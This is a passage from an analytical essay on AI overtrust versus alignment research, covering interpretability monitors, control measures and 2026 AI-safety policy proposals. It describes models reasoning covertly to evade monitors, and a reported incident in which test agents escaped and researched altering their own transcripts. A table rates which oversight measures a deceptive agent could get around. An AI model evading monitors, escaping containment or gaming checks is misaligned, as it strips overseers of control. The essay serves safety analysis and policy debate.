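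Defenders can look inside a model, which nobody can do with a dishonest employee. They can use AI to detect deception, so progress in AI helps them as well as a deceptive model. They can also put defences in the banks, networks and institutions that the model's actions have to pass through. A system that fooled its developers would still have to get past financial controls and safety regulations set up for other reasons.

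This is a strong reply to anyone who treats deception as unbeatable. Defenders also have an advantage the essay doesn't mention. They can run the same model thousands of times in slightly different situations and compare the results, which an investigator can't do with a bookkeeper suspected of fraud.

Looking inside the model has also started to work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a pattern of internal activity into a text description, and the other tries to reconstruct the pattern from the text alone. Researchers train the two copies together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the text has to carry information about the original pattern. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, researchers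 used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and those with the tool did better than those without it.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their case studies with other methods. Users should do the same, because a fluent description of a model's thinking is as easy to overtrust as any other fluent AI output.

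*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published by Anthropic on 3 December 2026, explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, which has proved difficult, and has turned to work that could help safety immediately or within about 18 months. The team has had more success turning internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

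The team is also in a hurry because the older method, reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, may be getting worse. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute warns that many monitoring techniques are new and have poorly understood limits, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade.

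Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated some of this when they wrote that the value of looking inside a model depends on how developers design it and how much they invest in the tools. Anthropic's statement confirms that the advantage is real, but also that defenders can't yet rely on it. Still, a monitor can be worth running even if it isn't the primary defence. One that catches half of all deceptive acts will halve the number that get through, as long as it doesn't miss the same ones as the other checks.

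Some model design is moving in the wrong direction. In September, Marcus (2026) responded in *Red Alert* to a report that OpenAI was trying out a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. He objected that this could make monitoring difficult or impossible. Marcus doubts that language models understand anything they do, but on this point he fully agrees with people whose main fear is misalignment.

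Investment has also been uneven. In December 2025, a year before Anthropic's statement, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was shifting toward practical problems. But nobody seems to have examined the model's internals in the most important case so far, the Hugging Face incident. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report on the incident for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none. METR also couldn't question the main model afterwards. The investigators worked mostly from what the agents had written, and some of the agents had been researching how to alter their own transcripts. Henry concedes that the tools for analyzing such a long episode with so many agents are still at an early stage.

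People who use AI to catch deceptive AI need to know whether the checker itself is honest, a problem METR faced when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the Hugging Face incident. A checker from a different developer would be less likely to share the unintended goals of the model it checks, though it might share that model's blind spots. Testing the checker on cases where people already know the answer would help, but only if it couldn't recognise them as tests.

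The downstream defences would work best against models that pursue goals of their own. *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (Mickens, 2026) argues that no safeguard based on language can be completely sound, because models compute with numbers and information can be lost when those numbers become words. This applies both to monitors that read written reasoning and to probes that look for concepts people have defined in words. Mickens concludes that developers will always need isolation that doesn't depend on reading the model's thoughts.

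Mickens recommends taint tracking, in which software labels all data that a model has produced, follows it through the computer system and keeps it away from places that an engineer has listed in advance. The invoice company could put its suppliers' bank details on that list. Then nothing the agent writes could change where the money goes, even after passing through three other programs. The protection would work whether the agent was confused, tricked by a fraudster or stealing.

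The company can't protect everything this way. An agent that pays invoices has to influence payments, so putting payments on the list would make the agent useless. As people hand over more work, the agent has to be able to influence more things.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that deception is an engineering problem, but calling it a "mere" one understates the difficulty. Most safety engineers guard against wear, weather and human error, which don't involve deliberate attempts to get around safeguards. Security engineers do face such attempts, and they don't assume a system is secure just because nobody has broken into it yet.

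### How the program's measures hold up

The table rates how well the program's main measures would work against a system that recognises checks and works around them. These ratings are judgments, and every measure would work better against a less capable system.

| Measure | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege and isolation | Still helps | An agent can't use access it doesn't have, whatever its goals. Unknown security flaws remain a danger. |
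| Exact rules that a separate program enforces | Still helps | The agent can't talk its way past a rule, though it can look for cases the rule doesn't cover. |
| Random, thorough audits | Still helps | The agent can't predict which actions people will examine. Audits will probably miss a single large act. |
| Delays and backups outside the agent's reach | Still helps | People can undo the damage if they recognise it in time. Some harm can't be undone. |
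| Several checks on each action | Weakens | One shared blind spot is enough, and the agent may find it. |
| Human approval | Weakens | The reviewer sees output that training or the agent has made look right. |
| Circuit breakers | Weakens | The agent can stay just below the limit, but the limit slows it down. |
| Monitoring of reasoning and internal activity | Weakens | It can expose plans that outputs conceal, but models increasingly reason without writing, and tools for reading their internal activity are not yet reliable enough. |
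| Liability | Weakens | It still rewards care before an accident, but it can't compensate for a catastrophe, and there may be no small accidents to learn from. |
| Error rates estimated from recognisable tests | Fails | The estimate describes only how the agent behaves when it thinks people are testing it. |
| The agent's own stated confidence | Fails | The agent can report whatever gets its work approved. |
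| More autonomy after a clean record | Fails | A competent deceiver would have the same record as an honest system. |

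## Should this agenda replace alignment research or accompany it?

Some of the overtrust program's measures would fail against an AI system that works around them, so anyone who wants the program to replace alignment research has to be confident that no such system will be built. Very few people in this dispute are that confident. Narayanan and Kapoor want alignment research to continue as one defence among several, and alignment researchers recommend many of the program's measures. The harder disagreement is over policies that reduce the danger from either overtrust or misalignment but may increase the danger from the other.

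### The case for resilience

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend an approach to policy that they call resilience, which the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A government that follows it prepares to limit the damage from shocks it can't predict. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe "no regret" policies that should help whatever AI turns out to be. Governments can protect the free press, hire technical experts, fund research on risks, set up early warning systems, require companies to report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

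Other resilience policies are riskier, such as encouraging companies to release open models, which anyone can download, and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor think these policies would help with ordinary risks but might make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, harder to control. They cautiously recommend the policies anyway and want governments to be ready to change course.

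A government that expects superintelligence might prefer to limit powerful AI to a few organizations it can monitor. It could license developers, restrict chip exports and ban open models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation and doubt anyone could enforce it, because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper.

They also expect it to make ordinary risks worse. If three companies supply every model, a flaw in one model exposes all the hospitals and banks that rely on it, much as worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers could study the models closely. And a government that relied on restricting access would have few other defenses if someone stole a model.

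Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to one kind of safety design bears most directly on overtrust. A developer who has trained a model to make good safety decisions may want to give it more information to decide with, such as a user's search history. At the invoice company, this might mean letting the agent read all the staff's email so it can judge which suppliers seem dishonest. If the agent then makes a mistake or a fraudster tricks it, far more is exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such measures add to the access and autonomy that people who fear superintelligence worry about.

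This is a good warning against trusting a model too much just because it seems aligned, but it isn't an argument against alignment research, which may well give a company reasons to trust its model less.

### Preparing before the evidence is clear

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then accelerates rapidly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, compares their treatment of speculative risks to an attitude toward COVID-19 that the economist Tyler Cowen described in early March 2020. Some people extrapolated from the virus's spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others thought that the world rarely changes so fast and that predicting a pandemic still required unproven assumptions. By the time anyone could prove those assumptions, it was too late to prepare.

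The reply concedes that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded, but argues that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they were sure they're safe. *AI is not normal technology* adds that a risk's priority depends on its probability multiplied by its impact, so a low probability alone doesn't justify a low priority.

Both arguments are sound, but they establish only that some preparation is worthwhile, not whether a government should fund research or license developers.

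The AI Futures Project values control (measures that limit the damage if a model is misaligned) mostly as a way to gain time while AI is close to human level. It compares the problem to espionage at the CIA, which presumably has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its own employees are Russian spies. A company that checks its agent's payments but never investigates what the agent is trying to do leaves a similar risk unaddressed.

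On nonproliferation, the AI Futures Project says it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. It expects the large companies' models to become dangerous first, so it would aim the rules at those companies, which would also limit their power. It also doubts that spreading AI widely makes it easier to respond to a shock. A government that needs to cut off a terrorist group's money would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

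Which side is right depends on what goes wrong. Having many suppliers helps when one product has a flaw, while having few helps when someone has to stop a system quickly. OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face because it was running them, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### What would change the skeptics' minds

In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He takes the possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it".

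Narayanan and Kapoor believe many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. An AI that improves its own design still has to wait for the results of a drug trial, and the improvement doesn't give it access to a bank's accounts. So a laboratory's announcement that its models had begun to improve themselves probably wouldn't be enough to change their minds.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted a clearer test of their view of AI as normal technology. It appears in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade.

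This test would give a result only after companies had deployed the systems, and researchers who started alignment work then might need years. An earlier sign would be a large, lasting acceleration of AI research as a whole. The eightfold increase in code at Anthropic doesn't show this, because both groups expect that when AI automates one part of research, another part will limit overall progress.

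The other side has also made testable predictions. When they signed the statement, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. If the world still looks ordinary in 2036, that will count against their forecasts.

### Where the common ground stops

The statement grew out of a workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Both groups agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

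Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful but that other ways of controlling AI will also help manage its effects. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems but considers alignment extremely important for strong AGI, because it expects the other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The two sides also disagree about whether self-improvement would produce an explosion in capability or run into bottlenecks such as a shortage of real-world data.

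The two groups agree about the next few years partly because both expected those years to be fairly uneventful. According to the *Asterisk* statement, the world in early 2029 will probably look much as it did in 2025, and AI won't be able to discover new science independently. That second forecast has already failed in mathematics, as the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows. Another shared forecast, that AI may still be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, remains open. If AI keeps beating forecasts about scientific discovery, the two groups may have to face their disagreement sooner than they planned.

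In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue from an international security perspective that people can't keep meaningful agency alongside AI unless competing powers are stable enough to build the institutions for it. Neither better verification nor better alignment would provide that stability.

### The option of refusing

Watters objects both to people who predict catastrophe and to people who call AI "normal." In her view, the first group gives technology all the power to act and humans none, while the second suggests that AI is the next step in a march of progress that nobody chose. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that engineers present their work as neutral progress although it serves the companies and government agencies that pay for it. She rejects the claim that people have no choice but to accept AI.

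*Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* observes that people use the supposed inevitability of AI to argue for both adopting it and preparing for speculative versions of it. Paris (2026), in *People Have the Right to Refuse AI*, criticises boosters in higher education who insist that AI is inevitable for the future of work.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own future, so it isn't quite fair to accuse them of treating AI as inevitable. But they do want AI to spread. The joint statement calls its diffusion through the economy "generally good", and in their own essay they look for ways to remove obstacles to adoption. Overtrust researchers can easily take for granted that a company will use an agent and study only how closely to check it.

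The program can accommodate refusal if its supporters take its standards seriously, since an agency shouldn't use an algorithm unless it can show that the algorithm suits the decision. Watters would probably want more than this, because she also asks who gets to set the standard. Refusal also works only for those who have a choice, as a school does when it decides whether to buy a chatbot. Hugging Face couldn't decline to take part in OpenAI's test.

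### The cost of being wrong

If governments and companies followed the overtrust program alone and models came to pursue goals of their own, isolation and random audits would still help. But nobody would know how to train a trustworthy model, and the damage might be permanent.

Suppose policymakers build everything around misalignment and it never becomes a serious problem. They would have wasted some research money, although tools for reading a model's internal activity might still help engineers find ordinary faults. Restrictions on who may build AI would do more harm. Fewer companies would compete, useful tools would arrive later, and regulators might have neglected hospital software that was hurting people. A later government could repeal the restrictions but would find it much harder to break up the companies that had grown powerful under them.

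Research and restrictions therefore need very different amounts of evidence. Take some invented figures, in which a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a year of alignment research costs $1 billion and a one-year pause in AI development costs $1 trillion. Each is worth its cost if

*r* × $100 trillion > cost

where *r* is how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe. The research needs to lower the chance by only 0.001 percentage points. The pause has to lower it by a full percentage point.

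Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Experts on AI catastrophe have neither kind of evidence, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

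The objection is much stronger against the pause than against the research. Suppose an expert estimates that the research would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and the pause by two, and both estimates are a hundred times too high. The research would still break even, while the pause would cost fifty times what it is worth. Research also doesn't restrict anyone's freedom. So a person can distrust every estimate of catastrophic risk and still support funding alignment research.

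### The proposals of 2026

The table sorts the main proposals by whether both camps could support them. Both camps endorsed reporting and auditing in their joint statement. The other entries are inferences from their published principles.

| Proposal | Both camps? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report serious incidents | Yes | Reports are useful whether a system made a mistake or worked around a safeguard. |
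| Outsiders test models but can't block them | Yes | Testing produces evidence that both camps want. |
| Companies must be able to shut systems down | Yes | An error that is spreading and an agent that is escaping both have to be stopped. |
| Government can order a shutdown | Partly | Support depends on who decides and on what evidence. |
| Government can block a release | Divides them | Skeptics doubt that anyone can judge the risks before deployment. |
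| A stronger model must wait before it helps build the next | Divides them | The wait matters most if self-improvement is dangerous. |
| Pause in development or ban on superintelligence | Divides them | The cost is high if the danger is not real. |

Incident reporting has advanced furthest. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, covers risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but as introduced it would stop states from adding substantive obligations of their own. That conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, which calls for several regulators. One of the sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law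 would.

The two camps may judge the proposals in the AI Kill Switch Act differently. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown.

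Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines loss of control as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. This covers a dangerous mistake as well as a misaligned goal, so officials could act without settling the argument between the two camps. They would still need to know which systems to turn off and when. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, think kill-switch proposals leave such questions dangerously unclear.

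As written, the bill would probably not have covered most of the incident that inspired it. It applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and most of them ran on a model the company never meant to release. Extending the reporting duty to internal tests would fix this, and both camps have reason to support it. Klonick's proposals would also cover such tests.

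The camps disagree about outside testing when the tester can block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares OpenAI's plan, under which the evaluator can't block a release, with Anthropic's, under which the government can block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Amodei models this on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The comparison is weak because a model, unlike an aircraft, may behave better when it recognises a test. This weakness should bother alignment researchers as much as skeptics.

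In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a rule aimed at recursive self-improvement, under which developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version.

Skeptics have less reason to oppose this 90-day wait than a general pause, since customers could still use the new model in the meantime. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI takes decades to spread through the economy, getting the next model three months later would do little harm. Given their principles, they have more reason to worry about enforcement and about rules that large companies can afford to follow but small ones can't. Alignment researchers may object that 90 days is too short to find well-hidden deception in a model.

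The politics are difficult too. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further by banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development.

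### Money and attention

Each side thinks the other gets too much funding. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities, and they want more funding for questions that matter if AI is a normal technology, such as how criminals actually use it. The AI Futures Project replies that at major AI conferences, papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. It also estimates that Microsoft alone has over 400 people working on responsible AI, while all companies together have about 125 researchers working on alignment and existential risk.

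These figures come from one party to the dispute. The second is a rough estimate, which the project made by taking a 2022 forecast of 500 such researchers worldwide by 2025 and assuming that a quarter worked at companies. They are also weak evidence about overtrust research, because a researcher who studies bias in hiring software isn't necessarily measuring whether clerks catch an agent's errors. The overtrust program could be short of money even if "normal" AI ethics as a whole is not.

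Much of this agenda doesn't draw on the same funds as alignment research. Companies have a commercial reason to make their agents reliable, since customers won't keep paying for one that books the wrong flight. Courts and insurers deal with liability, and hospitals can study how their own doctors use AI. Alignment research depends more on AI companies and on funders who worry about a danger that customers may never see. Some work, such as isolating test environments, serves both agendas.

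The two agendas compete more directly for staff and computing power inside AI companies. A safety team with a fixed budget can spend it on running each task a thousand times to measure rare errors, or on looking for signs that a model is hiding something. An experiment that serves both purposes, such as one that plants errors and opportunities to cheat in the same realistic tasks, makes better use of that budget.

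Public attention has recently focused on the more dramatic danger. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll, taken after the summer's incidents, in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. That concern can help pass laws that also reduce ordinary errors, but lawmakers have limited time. Lieu wants Congress to pass the kill switch bill before its session ends in January. If the bill passes without closing the gap for internal tests, OpenAI could repeat its July experiment without having to report the result under that law.
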